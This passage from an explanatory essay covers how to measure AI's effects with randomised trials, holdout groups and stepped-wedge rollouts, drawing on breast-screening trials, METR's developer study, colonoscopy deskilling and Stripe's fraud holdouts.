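The trial has to come before adoption, while ordinary NHS care still exists to serve as the control and the specialists needed for double reading are in post. According to NHS England, a successful trial could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists for other patients. The Royal College of Radiologists, cited by LBC, found that more than a fifth of breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030, while their number has grown by an average of only 2% in the past five years. Once the NHS has planned its staffing around one reader, it could not easily supply two for a new control group. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant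 Information Sheet* (2026) says the government and the screening services will use the results to decide whether to adopt AI nationally.

Before that decision, the Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (February 2025) had already declared that the technology enables one specialist to complete the screening process "safely and efficiently", which the trial is meant to test. Accuracy tests on old images cannot settle this. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system found 54.1% of cancers in 115,973 stored NHS mammograms, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. When researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the data had shifted enough that they needed to reset its threshold for flagging a mammogram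 as suspicious.

The evidence from women already in the trial would remain useful after adoption. The trial has already randomly assigned how the NHS reads each woman's mammogram, and an interval cancer appears before her next screening, so researchers can keep counting these cancers in all three groups even if every new mammogram goes to the AI. But after adoption they can't start a new trial that compares a better AI or a different reading procedure with two human readers.

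### Developers who would not work without AI

METR first measured how AI affects the speed of experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. Developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers recorded how long each task took. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer AI tools. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks.

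| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, later study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, later study | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means AI saved time. Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR's larger concern is that the estimates probably understate how much time AI saved.

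Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to refuse. Of the developers who joined, 30% to 50% said they left some tasks off their lists to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, but the share of tasks they withheld is unknown. One developer told METR they avoided listing work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away, but it thinks the main cause was developers' higher expectations of AI.

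When developers withhold tasks before the random assignment, the remaining tasks are still divided fairly, so the result is correct for those tasks but not for the developers' work as a whole. Some developers also abandoned tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, which makes the two groups less alike. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI. If people abandon mainly the tasks that would take longest by hand, working without AI looks faster than it is.

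Even the finished tasks were hard to compare. Some developers said that with AI they did work of different quality, such as writing more tests or documentation, or took on different kinds of task. Others did something else while an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by itself, was running, so they could not say how long the agent's task had taken.

### How withheld tasks change the answer

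Suppose every task takes equally long by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 60% on the other half, so it saves 35% overall. Developers submit all the tasks of the first kind but withhold 80% of the second. Of every 100 tasks, 50 of the first kind and 10 of the second enter the experiment, and the measured saving is

(50 × 10% + 10 × 60%) / 60 ≈ 18%

The experiment's estimate is about half the true saving. As in the invented hospital's before-and-after comparison, more data would not correct the error. With thousands of developers, the confidence interval would narrow around 18%.

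Suppose that a year later the AI saves 80% on the second kind of task and is no better at the first. Its true saving has risen to 45%. But developers are now even less willing to do the second kind by hand, and they withhold 95% of those tasks from the experiment. The measured saving falls to about 13%. A researcher who repeated the experiment every year would conclude that the AI was getting less useful, when it had improved so much that developers were withholding most of the tasks it helped with most. METR expects this kind of selection to worsen as AI improves.

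If researchers know how many tasks are missing, they can put bounds on the error. In the first year of the example, 40% of tasks are missing. If AI saves no time on them, the true saving is 11%, and if it saves all the time they would take, the true saving is 51%. The lower bound would fall further if AI slowed people down on some of the missing tasks, as it did in METR's first study. Asking developers how much time AI would have saved them could narrow this wide range, but METR has found that such estimates can be quite unreliable.

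METR believes that selection affected only a minority of its developers and tasks, so its bias may be smaller than in this example. Based on conversations with participants, it thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it describes its data as only very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The change from +19% to −18% among returning developers does not measure progress in AI, because the later figure covers ten of the original developers, who were paid less and worked on different tasks the second time.

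The Swedish researchers avoided this difficulty partly by entering every woman's mammogram automatically unless she objected, so radiologists could not hold back the ones they would have preferred to read with AI. METR's developers chose their own tasks, knowing that they would have to do a task themselves without AI if it was assigned to the comparison arm. A software company that randomised every job in its queue would come closer to the Swedish design, if its staff complied.

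### Ways to repair the experiment

METR has proposed several changes to reduce selection effects, most of which have a drawback. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade developers to accept working without AI, and they keep the tasks realistic. Giving everyone a fixed task prevents developers from withholding tasks, but the result then depends on how closely the fixed task resembles real work. METR had tried to avoid that weakness by letting developers choose their own tasks.

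Another proposal is to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would give developers less reason to hide particular tasks. METR expects that even more people would then refuse to join, since those assigned to work without AI would have to do so on every task. It also expects the experiment to be less able to detect an effect, because people differ greatly in how fast they work and this design can't compare the same person with and without AI.

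METR's remaining proposals have no human comparison arm. It plans to observe how its developers use AI, improve its questionnaires and test whether AI agents can complete tasks alone. Observation can show how widely AI is used. METR mentions that the AI tool Claude Code writes about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. But we can't tell from such a count how long the same work would have taken people.

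A trial can also lose its control group if people agree to work without AI but use it anyway. Paskov and colleagues, whose interviews covered 16 studies of how AI affects people's performance, list the control group's easy access to AI among the problems specific to trials of language models. If AI saves 35% of the time on every task and the control group secretly uses it for 30% of them, the measured saving drops to about 27%. Researchers can catch some of this by monitoring computer use, but they are unlikely to catch all of it when participants work from home on tasks they find tedious.

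The AI can also change during a trial, when its developer updates the model or its safety filters. The result is then an average over several versions, perhaps none of which is still in use. A partial remedy from the interviews is to use the same version throughout the study. Small samples make these problems harder to detect. The studies discussed in the interviews ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

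Researchers also have to decide what "without AI" should mean. A control group with no AI shows what AI has added since people worked by hand, while one with the tools people already use shows what a new system adds to those tools. Paskov and colleagues treat a control condition that doesn't match the relevant alternative as a flaw in what the study measures, which a larger sample can't fix. One of their interviewees complained that people confuse how well users perform with an AI today and how well they would perform after a few years' practice. The control group's performance may change over time too, as its members get worse at working by hand while the AI group gets better at using AI.

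### People who have become used to AI

The best-known evidence that this may happen comes from colonoscopy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* finds that the evidence that AI helps doctors detect disease is strongest in colonoscopy and breast screening. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems highlight suspicious spots on the screen.

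Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Doctors there then did some colonoscopies with AI and some without. The researchers compared those done without AI in the three months after the introduction with colonoscopies from the three months before it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

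The researchers attribute the fall to doctors coming to rely on the AI's prompts and searching less well without them. But this was a before-and-after comparison with no concurrent control group, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. The patients in the two periods may also have differed. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for recorded differences such as age and sex, but the data don't include every reason for sending someone for a colonoscopy.

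Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but paid less attention, or put less effort into examinations without AI because these had come to seem inferior. The study can't separate these explanations, which matters in practice because attention might return within days of switching the AI off, while a lost skill would need retraining. Whichever explanation is right, the human arm of a trial conducted in those three months would have found fewer adenomas than it used to.

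Suppose doctors who have never worked with AI find adenomas in 28 of every 100 patients. Doctors who are used to AI find them in 25 with the AI switched on and in 22 with it off. A randomised trial among the second group of doctors would correctly report that AI finds adenomas in 3 more patients per 100. Yet patients were better off before the AI arrived, when doctors found 3 more than they now do with it. In general,

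measured benefit = benefit over doctors who never used AI + what doctors lost by using it

Here that is 3 = −3 + 6. The trial counts the damage to the doctors' unaided performance as a benefit of the AI. A non-inferiority trial also becomes easier to pass, because researchers set its margin relative to a human arm that has declined.

The trial's result still applies to a hospital deciding whether to switch off its AI tomorrow, with the doctors it has, but not to a country deciding whether to adopt AI for the first time. A weakened human arm makes AI look better than it is, while withholding the tasks on which AI helps most makes it look worse. Both errors may have occurred in METR's experiment with software developers. One developer compared going back to the old way of working with crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If such developers work slowly without AI because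 they are out of practice, the experiment overstates the time saved on the tasks they submit, but it still misses the savings on the tasks they withhold. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

MASAI was open to the same problem, because its radiologists alternated between the two groups, so those reading for the control group had often used AI in other sessions. A rough check is to compare the control group's results with those from before the trial. The screening programme had been finding about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and the control group's rate at the safety analysis was 5.1. The recall rate had averaged 2.1% in the six months before the trial and was 2.0% in the control group. These figures show no sign that the radiologists had become worse at reading without AI, but this check also compares different periods and could miss a small decline.

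EDITH's readers will probably be in a similar position. Each centre runs all three groups, and according to the University of Warwick, a short introductory phase lets staff get used to the AI's results. The centres' detection rates from before that phase would allow the same check. To measure the loss properly, researchers would have to randomise doctors instead of patients, have some work with AI and others without it for many months, then test them all without it. They can do this only while some doctors have not yet used AI.

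## Keeping a randomised holdout without the AI

A trial's comparison arm ends with the trial. To keep a comparison group afterwards, an organisation can leave a randomised holdout, a small, randomly chosen share of cases that people continue to handle without the AI. Because the selection is random, the results of these cases estimate how the other cases would turn out now without the AI. In the invented hospital where a new drug hid the AI's harm, held-out patients would have received the same drug from doctors who used it well, so a large enough holdout would have revealed the 200 extra deaths per 100,000.

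### Who goes without, and for how long

Suppose a hospital wants to keep 5% of patients off an AI that warns of sepsis. It first settles which patients are eligible, because later exclusions could depend on how ill someone is. When an eligible patient arrives, a computer randomly decides whether to hide the AI's output from staff, with a one in 20 chance of hiding it. Patients whose output is hidden can have the same tests and treatments as everyone else. The AI can still store its predictions for them, so analysts can compare them with other patients who had the same score. Analysts count every patient in the group the computer chose, even if a doctor saw a hidden score.

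The hospital has to create the holdout group on purpose. In *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025) reject substituting patients who had a score but whom doctors left untreated. The scores influenced which patients went untreated, so those patients are not a random sample.

Randomising individual patients gives the most precise estimate for a given number of patients. But the same doctor then treats some patients with the AI and some without, and may apply to the second group what they learned from using the AI on the first. The hospital can instead randomise clinicians or whole sites, so that those in the holdout never use the AI. This makes the estimate less precise, because doctors and hospitals differ from one another. If the holdout is 10,000 patients from only two hospitals, one unusually good ward could determine the result.

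Choosing a new holdout group at random every few months shares the disadvantage, so nobody goes without the AI for long. But each person must stay in one group until the outcome has had time to appear, which in breast screening means until the next mammogram. Even then, earlier use of the AI affects the comparison. A small cancer that the AI found at a woman's last screening is no longer there for two radiologists to find at this one, so a newly held-out group would start with fewer undetected cancers than women who had never had the AI. Rotating clinicians is harder still, because a doctor who has spent a year with the AI may search differently without it.

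### Measuring the AI's effect or retraining the AI

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two uses of a holdout. A hospital can measure the AI's effect by comparing outcomes in the holdout with outcomes among everyone else, as in a randomised trial. Developers can also retrain the AI on held-out patients alone, because those patients' outcomes reflect the risk under ordinary care. Including other patients could lead the new version to underestimate risks where the old version had helped prevent harm.

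Retraining requires recent data, so developers can limit the holdout to the time just before each update. A hospital that wants to know whether the AI still helps needs held-out patients throughout the period it is assessing. The right number of held-out patients also differs between these two purposes, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated it for retraining.

### The best size for retraining

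A held-out patient loses the benefit of the current model but improves the next one for everybody else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here N is the number of patients between updates, and n is the number held out. The average cost of a held-out patient is k₁, and k₂(n) is the average cost of a patient whose doctor uses a model trained on n held-out patients. "Cost" can mean the number of bad outcomes. As n rises, the first term grows, while k₂(n) falls, quickly at first and then more slowly. Holding out one more patient is worthwhile as long as the small improvements for the other patients add up to more than the loss to that one.

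The formula has a single best holdout size, n, under four assumptions. The first two are that training on more patients improves the model and that each additional patient improves it less than the one before. The third is that a model trained on enough patients does better than no model, while one trained on too few does worse. The fourth is that care in the holdout is equally good whatever its size. In the simplest version, the model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the only harm counted is bad outcomes that perfect knowledge of each patient's risk would have prevented. The best n then grows with the square root of N, the total number of patients, so a health system with four times as many patients needs a holdout only twice as large, or half the share of its patients.

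Over many updates, the advantage of a holdout grows with the number of patients, N. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that with a holdout, the total number of preventable bad outcomes can grow as N<sup>2/3</sup>, so a population eight times as large would have about four times as many. If a hospital keeps its old model or retrains it on everyone, the total grows at least in proportion to N, so the same population would have at least eight times as many.

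To keep the total loss to the order of N<sup>2/3</sup>, the hospital has to update more often as it gets more patients. It makes about N<sup>1/3</sup> updates and holds out about N<sup>1/3</sup> patients for each, or N<sup>2/3</sup> in all. Errors from training on few patients and from changes in risk between updates each add a loss of the same order. If the hospital updates on a fixed timetable, changes in risk between updates add a roughly constant loss per patient, so the total grows in proportion to N even with a holdout. This total still approaches the loss of an ideal procedure that gets the same kind of data without holding anyone out.

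These results hold only if patients' risk without the model drifts noticeably but gradually, patients arrive at a steady rate, and preventable bad outcomes rise in proportion to the model's average squared error. If risk doesn't drift, keeping the old model is better than holding out any patients. If the model's error levels off above zero however many patients it learns from, the number of preventable bad outcomes with a holdout also grows in proportion to N, though it stays closer to the ideal than with the alternatives.

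Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues extend the result to any other method that leaves some bias in the estimated risks, but the theorem doesn't prove that every method without a holdout leaves such bias. They argue that these methods can't avoid it, because the records of patients treated with the model don't determine what their risk would have been without it. They concede that complete records of treatment might help, but doubt that anyone could say how much the score influenced a doctor's decision. An organisation whose AI triggers one well-recorded action has more options than the theorem implies.

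### The pre-eclampsia example

The paper's worked example is ASPRE, a score that uses early ultrasound scans to predict pre-eclampsia, a dangerous high-blood-pressure condition in pregnancy. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues set out the working in a 2023 preprint. They imagine a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year, in which doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest estimated risk. The score is updated every five years, which makes N about 400,000. The researchers took the accuracy of care without the score from a published study of national guidelines. They did not have ASPRE's original records, so they used synthetic records resembling them to estimate how fast the score improves with more data.

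The best holdout size was 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), or 2.6% of the total, with 8,172 expected cases of pre-eclampsia over the five years. A second method, which assumes less about how the score improves, gave 13,313 women and 8,164 cases. The case totals differ by only eight, so a hospital doesn't need to find the exact optimum. The researchers advise erring on the large side, because expected cases can rise faster when the holdout is too small.

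The same 10,271 women would probably not be enough to show whether the score prevents pre-eclampsia. The preprint gives the average risk without the score as 2.2% in one place and 2.35% in another, and its totals imply a risk of about 2.04% with the score. A comparison of the holdout with everyone else would have only about a 20% chance of a statistically significant result if the 2.2% figure is right, or about 55% if the 2.35% figure is right. For an 80% chance, the health service would have to hold out roughly 80,000 or 19,000 women, respectively.

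### How many people it takes to measure the effect

If p₀ is the rate of bad outcomes without the AI, p₁ the rate with it, and there are m people with the AI for each one held out, the number to hold out is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)/m] / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 sets 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For MASAI's rates of 1.76 and 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, the formula gives about 590,000 women in each of two equal groups (m = 1). A screening programme that holds out 5% (m = 19) would need about 330,000 held-out women out of 6.5 million.

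England's EDITH trial plans to enrol nearly 700,000 women in three years. At that pace, enrolling 6.5 million would take 28 years. A whole national programme would be faster, but the AI and the care around it would still change many times before there was a result. A smaller holdout would lengthen the wait and barely reduce the number of women held out. A 1% holdout would still need about 315,000 women, out of more than 31 million in the programme.

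If the difference is real, the 330,000 held-out women would have about 70 more interval cancers than they would have had with the AI. Radiologists would also have to do about 300,000 more readings, judging by the workload in MASAI. If the AI increases interval cancers, the held-out women would have fewer than they would have had with it.

Common outcomes need far fewer people. In each row of this table, the AI prevents about 12% of bad outcomes.

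| Rate without AI and with it | People per group, two equal groups | Held out at 5% | Total at 5% | Additional bad outcomes in the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.76 and 1.55 per 1,000 | 590,000 | 330,000 | 6.5 million | about 70 |
| 5% and 4.4% | 19,500 | 10,800 | 217,000 | about 65 |
| 20% and 17.6% | 4,200 | 2,300 | 46,000 | about 55 |

A group of hospitals could reach 46,000 patients quickly, yet the last column barely changes. For uncommon outcomes, the number of additional bad outcomes needed to confirm a benefit is roughly 8 divided by the fraction of bad outcomes that the AI prevents. A smaller benefit therefore takes more bad outcomes to confirm, about 67 for a 12% reduction and about 27 for a 30% reduction. Small harms are just as hard to detect. To show that the invented hospital's AI raised deaths from 4.2% to 4.4%, a 5% holdout would need about 83,000 patients out of 1.7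 million, which no single hospital could supply.

Randomising only the cases that the AI would change is more efficient. Suppose the fall from 5% to 4.4% happens because the AI raises an alert for 10% of patients and lowers their risk from 20% to 14%. The hospital could withhold a random 5% of alerts. Among 73,000 patients, it would need to withhold only about 360, which would lead to 22 additional bad outcomes instead of 65. However, this holdout can't detect harm to patients without an alert, whom staff may watch less closely because the AI didn't flag them.

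### Letting blocked payments through

Payment companies randomise in this selective way. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat described the method at Stripe, an online payment processor. Stripe's model gave every payment a fraud score, and the company blocked those that scored above 50. When Stripe retrained the model by the same procedure a year later, the new version did much worse. Fraudsters had adapted somewhat, but Manapat attributed most of the decline to the old model, which had blocked so many frauds that the new data no longer showed what payments would look like without it.

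Stripe let a random share of high-scoring payments through to see which ones cardholders later disputed. Manapat illustrated the arithmetic with made-up numbers. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50, and the company lets 5% of those through. Of these 5,000, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20, so the full 100,000 contain about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds score below 50 and go through. The model therefore catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%, and 80% of the payments it blocks are fraudulent. To train a new model, engineers give each released payment a weight of 20.

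Releasing a uniform 5% of blocked payments wastes money, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent and releasing it teaches the company little. Stripe instead released payments more often just above the cut-off and very rarely at the top, and weighted each one by 1 divided by its chance of release. Manapat suggested thinking of the losses as a budget, say $10,000 a month of fraud deliberately let through. But very small chances of release make the accuracy estimates unstable. A payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as 10,000 payments, so Stripe's estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window.

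The calculation also assumes that payments are independent, but they aren't when a fraudster tries the same card ten times in a row. Manapat's solution was to randomise the whole checkout session. A hospital faces the same choice of what to randomise when one patient triggers several alerts in a night.

Stripe could use the released payments to estimate how any number of new models or cut-offs would have performed. But this compares them with letting payments through unchecked, not with using human fraud investigators. Criminals also know that Stripe filters payments, and more of them would presumably try if it stopped, so the released payments understate how much fraud the filter prevents.

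Stripe adapted the method from research at Microsoft and Facebook on choosing which advertisements to show. Such holdouts raise few ethical concerns for online services because, as Chislett and colleagues remark, predicting who will click on an advertisement doesn't affect anyone's well-being. A service could also keep the same randomly chosen users off a recommendation system for a year. This would reveal slow effects that a two-week test would miss, such as people gradually losing interest.

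### Learning more from a small control group

Hospitals have fewer cases than Stripe and more reason to keep the holdout small. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) found a way to get more information from a holdout when the aim is to check a model's predictions. They used a trial at Michigan Medicine, a university hospital, that randomly assigned 1,518 discharged patients to receive follow-up phone calls or not. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer model from the records company Epic predicted readmission better than LACE, the simple index it already used. Since a phone call may prevent a readmission, analysts would normally test the models only on patients who got no call, and discard the rest.

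The new method reweights the patients who got calls so that they resemble patients who didn't. It does this in two ways and averages the results. The first uses the control group's data to estimate each patient's risk of readmission without a call. A patient with a 30% risk then counts as 0.3 of a patient who was readmitted and 0.7 of one who wasn't, whatever happened to them. The second starts from the patients' actual outcomes and adds back the readmissions that the calls probably prevented.

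The usual analysis needed more than 1,000 patients, 423 of them without calls, to reach 80% power to show that Epic's model was better. The reweighted analysis needed 200, or about 84 without calls if the proportions stayed the same. A cruder method that averaged the models' accuracy in the two groups needed nearly 500.

That fivefold saving comes from repeatedly resampling one trial, and it depends on good estimates of risk and of the calls' effect. "Power" here means only how often Epic's model came out better under a given method. The crude method also scored well on this measure, although Chen, Sjoding and Wiens prove that the method is biased. The saving applies only to questions about accuracy. It does not make a holdout of 84 patients any more informative about whether an AI reduces readmissions.

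The trial is also a precedent for withholding a routine service. The hospital already offered the calls, and the university's review board classed the trial as quality improvement, so patients didn't have to consent. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens say a practical advantage of randomising is that it keeps the team that makes the calls as busy as before, when pausing the service for everyone would leave them without work.

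### Whether it is right to withhold a working AI

Held-out patients bear extra risk for the benefit of others, and the amount varies greatly. At MASAI's rates, going without the AI would raise a woman's risk of an interval cancer by about 1 in 4,800. In the earlier sepsis example, a warning cut the risk of sepsis from 40% to 10%. Two groups of about 30 patients each could confirm a benefit that large, but about nine of the held-out patients would develop sepsis that a warning would have prevented.

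Chislett and colleagues consider three ways to choose the holdout. A simple random sample without individual consent gives the least biased data and doesn't systematically burden any group, but patients may reasonably expect their doctor to use every available tool, and nobody tells them that one is missing. Randomly chosen hospitals or regions treat everyone in the same place alike, but care then depends on where patients live, and a small number of sites may not represent the population. Volunteers know what they are giving up and can change their minds, but they differ from other patients. A model retrained on their data may therefore work badly for everyone else, and a comparison between the two groups would be hard to interpret. METR's experiment, which some developers turned down, suggests that a volunteer holdout would miss the people who expect the most from AI.

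An opt-out is a compromise between random selection and volunteering. The hospital tells patients about the holdout, selects patients for it at random, and lets anyone leave. In the MASAI trial, too few women opted out to distort the sample. Patients may be more worried about losing a tool already used in their care than about joining a trial of a new one. Chislett and colleagues warn that holdouts without consent could damage trust in the health system.

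The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that a holdout confines the harm to the people in it, whereas without one a misleading score can harm every patient. In the sepsis example, retraining the AI on patients it had helped made it rate later patients as low-risk, so staff left them untreated. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that such a score can falsely reassure doctors, leaving patients worse off than if they had no score.

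This argument concerns retraining, but a hospital that never retrains its AI also has a reason to keep a holdout. Without one, the hospital may never find out if the AI has begun to do harm, and any harm will continue for as long as the AI is in use.

Neither reason justifies every holdout. The cost formula works only if k₁ is finite, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that k₁ is in effect infinite where it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score. Chislett and colleagues compare two systems. SPARRA predicts the risk that someone in Scotland will need emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors see its scores alongside much else they know about a patient, so any harm from a missing score is likely to be small and slow, and a holdout is defensible. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes and alerts staff to sepsis, which can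 kill quickly. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout unacceptable here even with consent, partly because patients this sick are in no state to give it freely. They also point out that where a missing score is most dangerous, a wrong score usually is too, so the reasons for a holdout and the reasons against it both become stronger.

Their judgement of the sepsis model assumes that its alerts help. In ordinary trials, random assignment is fair because doctors don't know which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. Chislett and colleagues doubt that equipoise applies to holdouts. If researchers have shown that a model improves care, withholding it deprives patients of a benefit, and if it doesn't improve care, the hospital has no reason to use it. This argument overlooks hospitals that tested their AI years ago, when they used an older version and compared it with older care.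 Their doctors may not know whether the AI still helps, and then a new holdout is as fair as the original trial was. Where withholding the AI is still unacceptable, a hospital can keep some patients on an older version, though this compares the versions with each other and not with clinicians working without AI.

### When few people still work without the AI

The cost formula holds k₁ fixed, which means assuming that patients in a 1% holdout get care as good as those in a 50% holdout. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call this assumption fundamental. They discuss one violation, in which doctors learn from the score and apply the lessons to patients who don't have one. This doesn't greatly worry the researchers, because a lasting change is part of ordinary care, and the next model should predict risk under the care that doctors now give.

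That is a good answer for retraining but not for measuring the AI's effect, because the held-out patients are one of the two groups being compared. Suppose the AI truly lowers interval cancers from 1.76 per 1,000, the rate before radiologists had ever used it, to 1.55. If working with it has made radiologists better readers, the held-out women's rate might fall to 1.65. The measured benefit would then be about half as large, and the programme would need about four times as many people to detect it. If radiologists have instead got out of practice, the comparison overstates the benefit, as does a trial among doctors who are used to AI.

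A small holdout gives radiologists little practice at reading mammograms without the AI. Suppose 16 radiologists screen 100,000 women a year and each mammogram needs two readings, which makes 12,500 readings per radiologist. After the AI arrives, a 5% holdout leaves 10,000 readings without it, or 625 per radiologist if they are shared equally. The programme could instead give them all to two radiologists, who would each do 5,000 and stay in practice. But if those two are the best readers, the AI will look worse than it is.

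Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a broader version of this, in which some clinicians treat only held-out patients and the rest treat only patients whose care uses the AI, ideally with whole groups assigned at random. They note that this works only if habits picked up from the AI fade before the next period begins. Chance evens out the differences between readers when there are many sites, but with two radiologists, a programme would have to compare their earlier results with their colleagues' and adjust for the gap.

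A health system could test the assumption by varying the size of the holdout. It would randomly assign some hospitals to hold out 5% of patients and others 30%, then compare the outcomes of held-out patients between the two groups. If those in the 5% hospitals did worse, the likely cause would be that clinicians there had less practice working without the AI. The comparison would need many hospitals, and it could not detect a loss of skill that affected all of them equally.

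For tasks such as reading mammograms, a programme can monitor the skill of the human arm without holding out more women. Before the AI arrives, its radiologists read a set of stored images from women whose later health is known. Afterwards, the programme mixes a few of these images, or others of matched difficulty, into the unaided work each month. A falling score would show that the radiologists' unaided skill was declining, and by roughly how much. Emergency medicine has no equivalent, because a department cannot mix past patients in with current ones.

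## Randomising the order of a rollout

An organisation that is unwilling to withhold an AI from anyone permanently can still learn about its effects during the rollout. It can rarely switch every site on the same day, so some sites have to wait. If it randomises the order, the waiting sites form a randomised comparison group until their turn comes. This design is called a stepped-wedge rollout: all sites start without the AI and switch to it in random order. The human comparison group shrinks at each step and disappears when the last site switches, whereas a permanent holdout keeps one for as long as the organisation wants.

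### Four hospitals, five periods

The simplest layout, as *Stepped-wedge cluster randomised controlled trials* sets it out, has one more period than it has sites. Suppose four hospitals start with the same death rate, 5.0%. Better treatment lowers the rate by 0.2 percentage points each period in every hospital, and the AI raises it by 0.2 points wherever staff use it. Leaving chance aside, the hospitals would record these death rates:

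| Hospital | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0% | 5.0% (AI) | 4.8% (AI) | 4.6% (AI) | 4.4% (AI) |
| B | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4.8% (AI) | 4.6% (AI) | 4.4% (AI) |
| C | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.6% (AI) | 4.4% (AI) |
| D | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.4% | 4.4% (AI) |

No hospital's death rate ever rises. The death rate averages 4.6% across the ten entries with the AI and 4.8% across the ten without it, so the AI appears to prevent 200 deaths per 100,000 patients when it actually causes 200. This happens because the entries with the AI come from, on average, two periods later, when treatment was better. Comparing hospitals within a period gives the right answer. In period 3, for example, the rate is 4.8% in the two hospitals with the AI and 4.6% in the two without it.

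Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes (2017), in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples*, show how much adjusting for time can change a trial's result. Ten teams of English midwives were trained, in random order, to encourage them to offer a membrane sweep, a procedure meant to reduce the need to induce labour. Midwives performed it for 44.3% of women before the training and 46.4% after. The odds ratio was 1.11, where a figure above 1 means more sweeps with the training. Adjusting for time lowered it to 0.78, reversing the direction of the estimated effect, though neither figure was statistically significant. In a review of 32 published stepped-wedge trials, Hemming and colleagues found only 17 that had clearly adjusted for trends over time.

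### The standard model

Most analysts make this adjustment with a model that Hussey and Hughes proposed in 2007:

outcome = site effect + period effect + AI effect + error

In symbols, the outcome of patient l at hospital i in period j is

Y<sub>ijl</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> + θX<sub>ij</sub> + e<sub>ijl</sub>

Here X<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if hospital i has the AI in period j and 0 if it doesn't, so θ is the AI's effect.

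The site effect, α<sub>i</sub>, removes lasting differences between hospitals. Suppose hospital A takes the sickest patients and its death rate is always one percentage point higher than in the table. In period 2 its rate is 6.0%, against 4.8% elsewhere, a gap of 1.2 points. But the gap was already 1.0 points in period 1, before A had the AI, so only the remaining 0.2 points are attributed to the AI.

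The period effect, β<sub>j</sub>, removes changes that affect all the hospitals at once, such as the better treatment or a bad flu season. The error, e<sub>ijl</sub>, is the variation between patients that the other terms don't explain. The model cannot remove this variation, and its size affects the width of the confidence interval. If each hospital treated 10,000 patients per period, each death rate in the table would have a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, as large as the AI's effect.

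The model assumes that all hospitals follow the same trend and that the AI changes the outcome by the same amount in every hospital and period. Hemming and colleagues describe ways to relax both assumptions, for instance by letting the trend differ between groups of hospitals. In the midwifery trial, relaxing them barely changed the estimate but widened the confidence interval.

### Why the last period cannot separate the AI from the trend

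In period 5 every hospital has the AI, so each death rate is the sum of a site effect, the period effect and the AI effect. Earlier periods help to estimate the site effect, but the period 5 data can't separate the period effect from the AI effect. The 4.4% in the table fits equally well with a trend that has reached 4.2% and an AI that adds 0.2 points, a trend that has stalled at 4.4% and an AI that does nothing, or a trend that has turned upward to 4.6% and an AI that lowers the rate by 0.2 points.

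An analyst can use the AI effect from periods 2 to 4 to choose between these explanations, but only by assuming that the effect has not changed since. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025), in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*, examined what the standard model estimates when the effect does change from one calendar period to the next. It is a weighted average of the effects in the different periods. With four hospitals switching one at a time, their formula gives period j a weight of

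6(j − 1)(5 − j) / 60

The weights are 30% for period 2, 40% for period 3, 30% for period 4 and zero for period 5. Any later period in which all the hospitals still have the AI also gets a weight of zero, so the hospitals could keep recording deaths for ten years and learn nothing more about whether the AI's effect had changed.

### An early trial in Houston

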